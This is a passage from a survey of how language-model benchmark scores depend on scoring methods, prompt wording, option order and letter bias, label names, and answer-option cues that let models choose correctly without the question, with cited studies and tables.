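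| Continuing a description of a scene (HellaSwag) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| Film-review sentiment, two labels (SST-2) | 63.6% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 47.2% | 25.4% | 58.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 75.4% | 75.4% | 74.7% |

To check that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a test of cause and effect. In the original version, the model completes "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the model reads each reason in turn and the software scores the same sentence about the bar closing, so neither wording has an advantage. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the scored text from about −16 to −20 in the original version but left it at about −12 in the reversed one. The overall scores are less convincing than this example, because raw scoring improved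 on the reversed test for only four of the eight models, with one tie. However, the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

In classification, dividing by the prior multiplies each label's score by a factor that is the same for every text, like the correction for a model that chooses "World News" too often. The benefit of dividing by the prior also varies with the prompt. Over 15 wordings of the sentiment task, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's average score only from 72.5% to 74.8%, and the standard deviation across wordings was at least 14 points with or without it.

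Conversational models add another source of disagreement because they often begin with a phrase such as "Sure" or decline to answer. The first-token probabilities of the letters may then be a poor guide to the answer the model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared letter and text scoring on six models instructed to give only a single letter. On MMLU, the two methods gave different answers on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which scored 41.0% by text and 34.9% by letter. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the answers differed on 13.2% of questions, and the score was only 1.7 points lower by letter.

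*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gap for Google's Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2% on MMLU by letter, barely above chance, and 50.8% by text. These models are now old, and the problem shrinks as models get better at following the instruction to start with a letter. But a low letter score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge or started its reply with something other than a letter.

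Text scoring has its own errors. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it failed that subject completely, whereas letter scoring always produces a choice. Extracting the choice from the text can also fail. Wang and colleagues found that, on a survey of political and social opinions, simple string matching identified the model's choice in only 55% of responses, compared with 99% for a small model they had trained for the task.

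### How the prompt changes the result

Whether letter or cloze scoring gives the higher score depends strongly on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without giving them examples. On five tests made up of questions, letter scoring beat cloze scoring by 23 to 36 points on average. On MMLU, letter scoring gave 63.6% and cloze scoring gave 40.1%. On three tests where the model chooses the continuation of a text, cloze scoring won by 7 to 36 points.

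HellaSwag shows the largest reversal. One item of this kind describes a man who puts bread in a toaster and pushes down the lever, and asks what happens next. The models averaged 70.8% under cloze scoring, but 34.4% when they had to choose a letter, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues suspect that cloze scoring suits these items because it resembles the models' original training to continue text. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the list of options, so letter scoring suits it better.

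A small classifier trained to pick the scoring method for each item raised accuracy, while rules written by people often lowered it. However, the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer, so some of the gain could come from learning which letters models tend to choose. For the same reason, nobody could use it in this form on new texts whose correct answers are unknown.

Prompt wording also affects classification. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten minimal prompts, which barely describe the task, with ten instruction prompts, which state it and list the labels. On SST-2, the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 averaged 69.2% with minimal prompts and 85.4% with instruction prompts when its choice was read by comparing the probabilities of the label words. The standard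 deviation across wordings fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points.

Minimal prompts looked far worse under text scoring. With them, the same model scored only 4.1% on SST-2 because it tended to continue writing about the film instead of naming a label. A probe trained to read the model's internal activations showed only small differences between the two kinds of prompt until the final layers. This suggests that the model had largely identified the sentiment but was unlikely to output it as a label.

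Instructions did not always help. All three models that Pecher and colleagues tested did worse with instructions on news topics when scored by label probabilities, and the base version of Llama 3.2 fell from 82.6% to 77.6% on SST-2. Giving two examples per label was more effective on SST-2, though the task is then no longer zero-shot. With minimal prompts, the examples raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut the standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4 points.

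Even a clear instruction can fail if the text contains another one. Guo and colleagues gave models a short note about a passage, along with a quoted reading question that ended by asking for A, B, C or D. The models had to forecast how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter "A" a probability of nearly 1 and the five permitted numbers a total of about 5 × 10⁻¹². The model was answering the quoted question first, but the software rescaled the numbers' tiny probabilities, so the result looked like a normal forecast.

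The resulting forecasts from three Qwen3 models did not distinguish readers who would succeed from readers who would fail, with an average AUC of 0.493. AUC is the chance that a success receives a higher forecast than a failure, so guessing gives 0.5. When Guo and colleagues began the models' reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.615. The same problem could arise in classifying customer e-mails if an e-mail contains its own question.

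A simple precaution that requires no labelled examples is to check the option mass, the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same check on their method for getting Jev-style decisions from ordinary open models. It revealed a formatting error with OpenAI's gpt-oss, where the option mass was 0.000 although the answers looked plausible. However, a low option mass can indicate a problem without proving there is one. In another of Guo and colleagues' experiments, "True" and "False" had almost no probability, yet comparing their probabilities still separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.860 on a trivia test.

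### Order and letter bias

Order bias is a tendency for the chosen answer to depend on where an option stands in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured it by moving every keyed answer in MMLU to the same letter. They tested 20 models of that time, including these:

| Model | Original order | All answers at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
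|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA trails GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points in the original order but beats it when every correct answer is at A. Averaging each model's four results gives 53.4%, 50.5% and 67.2%, each within about a point of that model's original score. So when the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, the bias changes which questions a model gets right much more than it changes its total score.

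A model may prefer the first option because it comes first or because its letter is "A". To separate these explanations, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that "B" could stand beside any option in the list, and in another test removed them and asked for the text of the option. They measured bias by computing accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D and taking the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, shuffling the letters barely changed the bias, from 5.5 to 5.1 points, and removing them reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the bias for most models, while the effect of position varied. Llama 2 13B, however, became slightly more biased without letters.

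Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the option orders that most helped or hurt the model on each question. On a test of logical deduction, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 84.2% in the worst orders and 97.3% in the best. The older InstructGPT ranged from 24.6% to 98.7% on the same test. Shuffling the options once would not produce swings this large, because finding the extremes requires knowing the correct answer and using a different order for each question. A program that always chose "A" would range from 0% to 100%. GPT-4's lowest score is still useful because it gives the share of questions the model answered correctly even in the least favourable order.

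Their explanation is that order matters most when a model is undecided. Many of the questions whose answers changed with the order had two similar options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive" as descriptions of most items in shops. Tests on which models made more errors also tended to show a wider range of scores across orders. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this account. When they corrected for letter bias, the model mostly changed answers in which it had low confidence, usually to its original second choice.

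Recent open models still show the bias in classification. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models, including versions of Qwen3, on sorting customer messages into 20 banking intents and newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Reversing the list of options changed 33% of the answers on each task. On a yes/no task about detecting malicious instructions, it changed 18%. These figures come from letter scoring and don't include the strongest commercial models, so they don't show how far the leading systems have overcome the bias.

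### Correcting for order and letters

The most direct correction is to present the same item several times, rotating the options so that each appears once at every position, and average the results. Zhang and colleagues show why this works if each option's raw score is a sum of two parts:

s(i, j) = cᵢ + bⱼ

Here cᵢ is the model's support for option i and bⱼ is its bias towards position j, including the letter printed there. With K options, averaging over all K rotations gives

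average score of option i = cᵢ + (b₁ + … + b_K) / K

The second term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose a model's support is 1 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", with a bias of 1.5 towards A and none towards B. If "positive" is at A, it wins by 1.5 to 1. If "negative" is at A, it wins by 2.5 to 0. Averaging over the two orders gives "negative" 1.75 and "positive" 0.75, which restores the original difference of 1.

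The drawback is that each item needs as many readings as it has options, so an item with twenty options needs twenty. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed PriDe, which rotates the options on only a small share of the test items, such as 5%, to estimate the model's bias toward each letter, called a prior. It then divides the letter probabilities on the remaining items by these priors. If the prior is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, and a new item gets 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, dividing gives 0.79 and 1.50, so the corrected choice is B. With four options and rotations on 5% of the items, PriDe needs an average of 0.95 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 readings per item.

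| Correction and test | Readings per item | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, MMLU (Zheng and colleagues) | 4 | +4.9 points |
| PriDe, MMLU (Zheng and colleagues) | 1.15 | +1.2 points |
| Rotations, 20 banking intents (Zhang and colleagues) | 20 | +7.2 points |
| Rotations, 20 newsgroup topics (Zhang and colleagues) | 20 | +5.9 points |
| Rotations, yes/no task (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 | No clear gain |

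Rotations probably gain more than PriDe partly because averaging several readings of a question evens out accidental errors as well as removing letter bias. Zheng and colleagues compare rotations to a panel of experts for this reason. Rotations still don't remove all dependence on order. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the share of answers that changed when the list was reversed fell from 33% to 14% on banking intents and to 18% on newsgroups. Rotating a list changes each option's position but mostly keeps the same neighbours, which may also influence the choice. With two options, the share necessarily fell to zero, because the two rotations cover both possible orders.

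Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of readings by stopping once one option had a large enough lead. One model needed about 11 of 18 readings on one task and 9 of 20 on another, and by their statistical bound, the results agreed with the full average on at least 99% of inputs. The procedure did not reach that guarantee for another model on the same two tasks. On a public set of 213 typed decisions, rotations did not measurably change accuracy, so a large gain on a 20-label task may not carry over to other tasks.

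AnyJev can also divide out a label prior, which it estimates by averaging the model's predictions over unlabelled texts. This raised accuracy on banking intents by another 1.5 points, to 75.2%. But the average also reflects how often each label really occurs, so dividing by it removes useful information. Zhang and colleagues warn that accuracy falls when the labels are very unevenly distributed.

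Wang and colleagues found that, for the two models whose letters and written answers disagreed more than half the time, scoring the written answer was less affected by the order of the options than scoring the letter with PriDe correction. Scoring the written answer had no such advantage for Mistral 7B, which usually began with the letter that matched its written answer.

### When a label's name outweighs its definition

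In classification, the name of a label can also pull a model away from the rule it is supposed to apply. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested whether such models follow an option's name, such as "billing", or its definition, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". They changed the names and definitions separately on 833 items from SST-2 and two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. The results for one version of Laya and for Von, two small open models built on Jev's interface, were very different:

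| What the model receives | Laya | Von |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names and correct definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Letters as names, correct definitions | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary names, no definitions | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Letters as names, no definitions | 56.9% | 51.0% |
| Swapped names, correct definitions | 13.6% | 85.1% |

In the last row, the option named "positive" has the definition of a negative review and vice versa, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the definition. Laya scores 13.6%, far below chance, because it mostly still labels by name. With two labels, a model that ignored the definitions and was right by name 86% of the time would score about 14%. The second row shows that Laya can use the definitions when the names are uninformative, and the third shows that adding definitions to informative names doesn't help it.

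The cause was a small difference in how the software writes the input. Laya's input contains each name followed by its definition, while Von's contains only the definition and uses the name just to report the answer. Azizi and colleagues changed the inputs without changing either model's weights. With the names removed, Laya scored 80.7% whatever the options were called. With names added, Von's score under swapped names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%.

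This result is evidence against earlier researchers' view that the specialized component that produces the option probabilities is to blame. Ordinary language models provide further evidence, because they lack that component and also lost 30 to 55 points on these tasks when names and definitions conflicted. Azizi and colleagues could not examine Jev's internals, so the explanation applies only to the open systems.

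Even when nobody has swapped the names, an option's name can conflict with its definition if the definition is more specific than the name suggests. In a set of invented support tickets, the definition stated when to escalate a case, for example when a customer on a certain plan asked for a refund. Laya followed these rules on 74.2% of tickets when the options were called "escalate" and "hold" and on 89.3% when they were called "A" and "B". Another version of Laya showed almost no difference. On the ordinary classification tasks, however, removing the names lowered Laya's score by about four points. Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice with different names but the same definitions. If the probabilities change, the names are affecting the answer.

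Training can make models rely less on label names. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026) trained speech models on labels whose names changed at random, so that only the definitions showed what the labels meant. When names contradicted definitions, the models kept 68% of their performance, compared with 21% after ordinary instruction training. However, two of the three models did worse on the original labels than after ordinary instruction training, so learning to rely on definitions can make familiar names less useful.

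### Do these effects raise or lower a score?

Surface-form competition and first-token mismatch usually lower scores unfairly, because a model loses points on items it would have answered correctly under another scoring method. Underspecified prompts often do the same, especially under text scoring. Comparisons between models also become unfair, because a model that starts its replies with "Sure" loses more points than one that starts with a letter.

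Letter bias can raise or lower a score. In an exam with evenly distributed answers, it mostly cancels out in the total, apart from the points that rotations recover. In classification, the labels usually keep the same order for every text, so a preference for "A" becomes a preference for one label. In one task, a model judges whether two news sentences mean the same thing, and 68% of the pairs do. If the model can answer correctly for half of each kind of pair and chooses "A" for the rest, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 84% when "A" stands for "same", but 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 66% when "A" stands for "different".

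Whether label names distort a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. When the names match the annotators' choices, they raise the score, which is legitimate if the user only wants correct labels. But the score then overstates how well the model follows written definitions, since Laya did just as well without the definitions. When the labels follow an annotation convention that differs from what the names suggest, a model that relies on the names loses points even if its instructions include the convention.

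Differences in score between reasonable wordings of a prompt are mostly noise, and averaging over several wordings reduces it. If a tester tries many prompts on the test items and reports only the best result, the reported score will tend to be too high. For Llama 3.1 on SST-2 with minimal prompts, the standard deviation across wordings is 7.3 points. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of ten wordings would be expected to score about 11 points above the average. Choosing the prompt on separate labelled texts avoids this bias.

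## Can models pick the right option without reading the question?

The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. To measure this, testers hide the question and ask the model to choose anyway. The share it gets right is its choices-only accuracy. If answering requires the question, this accuracy should be close to chance, or slightly above it when some letters are correct more often than others. Hiding the question is a partial-input test, which gives the model only part of what the task supposedly requires. On reading tests, researchers often remove the passage instead.

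### Early partial-input tests

The Story Cloze task of 2016 gives a model the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a woman at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. In the right ending she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one John is happy about the rejection. The task's makers had the same person write both endings to each story, so that nobody's personal style could reveal the answer. They also tried nine simple methods, all of which scored about 50%, the chance level.

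Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, picked the right story ending 72.4% of the time with a classifier that was not given the stories. It used only the length of each ending and short sequences of words and characters. Wrong endings were slightly shorter than right ones (8.47 words against 8.75) and had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". People apparently write differently when asked to write a wrong ending. A neural language model that was given the stories scored 67.7%.

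Researchers found similar clues in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone. On six of ten datasets, it did significantly better than always giving the most common label, even though judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both.

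In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks on versions of five reading comprehension datasets with either random questions or uninformative passages. Some of their results are below. The networks differ between rows, so the figures are only comparable within a row.

| Test | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
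| Children's books, missing verb | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's books, missing preposition | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Missing person in a news story (Who-did-What) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Missing name in a CNN news summary | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Answer copied from an encyclopaedia passage (SQuAD, word-overlap score) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the children's book test, the model reads 20 sentences and fills in a word missing from the next one, choosing from ten candidates. For verbs and prepositions, the model did better without the 20 sentences, presumably because the sentence with the gap contains most of the relevant evidence. The CNN test was harder to answer from partial input. Its makers had replaced all names with anonymous markers, so a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about particular people. Kaushik and Lipton recommended reporting question-only and passage-only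 results for every new reading test.

People can also score well above chance on reading questions without seeing the passages. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) showed this with undergraduates in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, using questions from the US college admissions test. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension.

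Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994. In their analysis of reading questions from the SAT and other entrance exams, features of the passages explained much of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, while features of the questions explained little. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from the original research group, relays this objection. The two findings are compatible, because a difficult passage can make a question harder for students who read it even if others can beat chance without it. In a trial of the revised SAT reported by Education Week (1994), students without the passages beat chance but did worse than students who had read them, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, still classed more than 60% of the revised test's questions as flawed.

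### Cues in the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answers in current benchmarks from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. The scores in the last column are corrected for guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected score |
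|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. In its original four-option version, a model could score well by choosing the odd one out. The makers responded by keeping only one wrong option per question, but the classifier still picked the right answer 83% of the time.

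With two options, and the right answer in first place half the time, the best possible result without the question is

highest choices-only accuracy = ½ (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between lists that have the right answer first and lists that have it second. It is 0 if the two kinds of list are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. An accuracy of 83% implies a TV of at least 0.66. The true distance may be larger, since a better classifier might use cues that this one didn't.

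MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU. Its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options, increasing the total number of options per question from four to ten. This lowered the accuracy expected from random guessing from 25% to 10%, but the classifier's accuracy rose slightly. The two tests don't contain exactly the same questions, so the extra options may not account for the whole change.

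One likely reason is that people wrote the correct answers and a machine wrote many of the wrong ones, so any habit in the machine's writing marks an option as wrong. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) proposed this explanation for HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct continuations and a language model wrote the distractors. But different authors can't be the only cause, because the classifier reached 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU, where a language model wrote every question and every option. Wrong answers seem to read differently from right ones even when the same author writes both, as with the Story Cloze endings.

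A much simpler cue is an option's frequency in ordinary text. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a guesser might choose Paris because it comes up most often. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tested this strategy on three sets of science exam questions, using Wikipedia to estimate how common each option is. Always choosing the most common option scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. Machine-written distractors were often about as common as human-written ones, so this cue probably doesn't explain why the machine-written ones are easier to spot.

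Cues are also hard to remove. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected partly to reduce them. Models that were only prompted with the options did worse on it than on HellaSwag, but Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

### What the strongest models extract

Fine-tuning reveals cues that an ordinary model might never use. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown just the options. The strongest current models, however, can use such cues without fine-tuning. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal court judges. One question concerns which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. The correct answer is "minor everyday transactions". One distractor is "various everyday transactions", a phrase the law does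 not use, so a reader who knows the civil code could identify the right option without the question.

Ovcharov tried to filter out questions that models can answer from the options alone. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, in eight random orders, and dropped the questions it answered correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options, below the chance level of 25%. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, so filtering a test with one model doesn't prevent stronger models from answering without the question.

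Most of the other models scored close to 25%. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to do somewhat better, at 29.2%, but this came from letter bias. Ovcharov calculated what each model would score from its habits alone:

habit score = q_A × g_A + q_B × g_B + q_C × g_C + q_D × g_D

Here q is how often the model picks a letter and g is how often that letter is correct. Llama picked A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions, so its habit score was 28.7%. Its excess was 0.5 points, compared with 26.5 for GPT-5.6, whose answers were almost evenly spread over the four letters.

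Whether models can pick the right option without the question depends more on the kind of option than on the subject. Another legal benchmark, LEXam, has options such as "i and iii", which refer to numbered statements in the question. These options contain no legal content, and models score at chance on them when the question is missing.

### Inferring the missing question

Models sometimes use more than superficial cues to pick the right option without the question. Balepur and colleagues tested four open models on ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, the model scored higher when shown only the options than it would have by always giving the most common answer letter. To find out how, they first had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests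 that they compare the options.

They also had each model write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing an option directly. They examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 chose the right answer and had written a question that the options could answer. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the hidden one.

Newer models describe their reasoning before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Every model beat chance when given only the answer choices, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved scores in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it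 was missing. Longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy without the question.

They also read 180 of the written explanations from three models on ARC and sorted the strategies into five kinds:

- recalling a fact that supports an option
- eliminating options that are false in themselves
- noticing a pattern, such as three options that are all non-renewable resources
- guessing the missing question
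- relying on a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

Shallow cues were more common in failures than in successes. When a model guessed the missing question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose wrongly, the figures were 9% and 13%. Part of this gap is expected, because a model that has guessed the real question will usually know the answer. The model's written reasoning may differ from the process that produced its choice, though it passed some checks. For instance, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the written reasoning more than 90% of the time.

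One ARC item contains a shallow cue that a test writer can remove. It asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

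Students without the passage use similar strategies. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave SAT-style questions without passages to able students at eight secondary schools and asked how they had chosen their answers. Most commonly, the students looked for answers consistent with the other questions and reconstructed the passage's main theme from the whole set of questions. These strategies also led to more correct answers than the others.

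When a test is public, a model may remember a question instead of inferring it from the answer options. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models used the options to reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions in four medical benchmarks. Those benchmarks could have been in the training data, so it is unclear how many of these questions the models inferred and how many they remembered.

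### A shortcut that exists and a shortcut that a model takes

A model that scores well when shown only the answer choices can answer many items without the question, but it may still use the question when it has one.

GPT-5.6 answered 95.8% of a sample of Ovcharov's filtered items correctly with the question, and 51.5% of the full set without it. If the sample is representative, the model needed the question for at least 44.3% of the items (95.8 − 51.5). The scores don't show whether it used the question, the cues in the options, or both for the rest of its correct answers.

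Researchers can test whether a model ignores part of its input by changing that part and checking whether the model's answer changes. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this for language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took items that a model had labelled correctly from partial input and edited the rest of the input so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input mostly switched to the new label, even though the unedited part still contained a strong cue for the old one. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on more tasks and found that some models do rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

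Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built pairs of multiple-choice questions with the same two options but different correct answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and the sun is correct for one question and the rain for the other. A model that ignores the questions and picks the same option both times gets one question in each pair right, so it scores 50%.

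They found 820 such questions in six commonsense datasets and compared how 12 models ranked on them and on the original tests. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) was 0.88 when the prompt contained five worked examples and 0.91 when it contained ten. A tau of 0.88 means that only about four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Cues in the options were therefore not the main reason models ranked as they did on the original tests.

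This is good evidence that multiple-choice tests can rank models fairly despite the cues, at least for the open models of early 2024. It is less informative about the level of the scores. The strongest models now extract far more information from the options than weaker ones do, so the comparison would need to be repeated with them.

*BenchMarker* (2026) gives another reason not to treat choices-only success as a measure of inflation. Models had much higher ordinary accuracy on items they could answer from the options alone than on other items. But on the items where that success came from a shortcut, ordinary accuracy was slightly lower than on other items. Many of the items that models can answer without the question may simply be easy.

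### What a multiple-choice system should do

Shah, Gupta and Roth (2020), in *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?*, approached the problem from the other side by listing three expectations that a system which understands language should meet:

1. **Monotonicity:** making a wrong option even less plausible should not lower the score.
2. **Sanity:** the system should do poorly when the question or the options are missing.
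3. **Reading:** the system should choose only answers that the supplied text supports, and so do poorly without that text.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on multiple-choice datasets and then tested it. To test monotonicity, they replaced a wrong option with a copy of the question, and replaced that option's supporting text with ten more copies. The new option is absurd but shares many words with the question. RoBERTa's accuracy on QASC, a set of school science questions, fell from 85.2% to 7.9%. It also failed the other two expectations. On RACE, the English reading exam, it scored 62.8% without the question and 49.1% without the passage, where guessing would score about 25%.

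Shah and colleagues then trained the model to judge each option separately as right or wrong, so it could no longer succeed just by finding the best of four. They also added training examples with missing or mismatched questions, options or passages, all labelled wrong.

| Test condition | RACE, ordinary training | RACE, new training | QASC, ordinary training | QASC, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
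| Complete input | 84.8% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 82.6% |
| One absurd option | 45.8% | 72.4% | 7.9% | 38.0% |
| No question | 62.8% | 12.4% | 34.3% | 12.3% |
| No supporting text | 49.1% | 20.6% | 55.8% | 34.7% |

The most convincing improvement is on absurd options, because the new training included no examples of that kind. The model still falls far short of the expectation, since one absurd option lowers its score on QASC by 44.6 points. Its poor results with missing input are less informative, because the training had taught it to reject such input. Its score of 12.4% on RACE without the question is well below chance, which suggests that its choices still depend on which option is correct, but that it now tends to avoid that option.

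The expectation that a model should rely on reading the text doesn't suit tests of knowledge such as MMLU. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other people might let a model use its own knowledge when the text is missing.

### Why classification is different

In classification, the options give no clue to the answer for a particular text because they are the same for every text. Without the text, a model can do no better than always choose the most common label.

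*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes to give exams some of this protection by pooling the options of several questions into one list. A model that could always recognise a correct answer by its style would score 100% on four separate four-option questions without reading them. If all 16 options were in one list, it could still find the four correct answers but would have to guess which belongs to which question, so it would average 25%.

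The shortcuts in classification are in the texts instead. Language inference has a fixed label set, and the cues that Poliak and colleagues found were in the wording of the hypotheses. In one large dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in hypotheses that follow from the premise, as Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recall in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A model can learn to answer "doesn't follow" whenever the hypothesis contains one of these words.

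Relying on individual words to classify a text can be harmless. Cues in an exam's distractors disappear when no options are supplied, but cues in a text are still there when the model is used in practice. Words such as "goalkeeper" are real evidence that a news item belongs under Sports. These cues can mislead when the model is applied to a different kind of text. "Unpredictable" is usually praise for a film's plot, so a model trained on film reviews may misread a complaint about an unpredictable washing machine. Negation causes errors even within film reviews, as when a film is described as "neither funny nor witty".

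To test for such shortcuts, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets. Someone who knows the task well makes small changes to a test item, usually to change the correct label, and the model has to label both versions. One of their film reviews calls the premise "promising" and the gags "copious" but says the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. A program that counted positive and negative words could easily label it positive. In the edited version, the premise is "perfect", the gags are "hilarious" and the film creates a "deep connection", so the label changes from negative to positive.

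BERT, a 2018 language model fine-tuned on the original training reviews, scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on 488 edited reviews. It labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder.

If BERT's 93.8% accuracy holds for the 488 originals, these figures imply that it was almost never wrong about both versions of a review. In about 22% of pairs, it was right about one version and wrong about the other, which means it gave the same label before and after the edit even though the correct labels are opposites.

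Accuracy fell by 9.6 points on sentiment, while the score on DROP, a reading test that requires reasoning about numbers, fell by 25.7. Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks directly, because the models and edits differed. Their edits to film reviews changed many of the keywords along with the meaning, so a model that only counts words would get some edited reviews right. Moving a single "not" would be a stricter test. Contrast sets can show that a model has not fully learned a task, but they can't rule out failures on changes that nobody tried.

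## How far do scores fall when the options are removed?

Scores usually fall when testers remove the options and ask for a free response, in which the model writes its own answer. The drop is sometimes more than 30 percentage points. But part of it occurs only because the model can no longer pick the right option by luck, and some questions don't make sense without their options.

### Why choosing can be easier than answering

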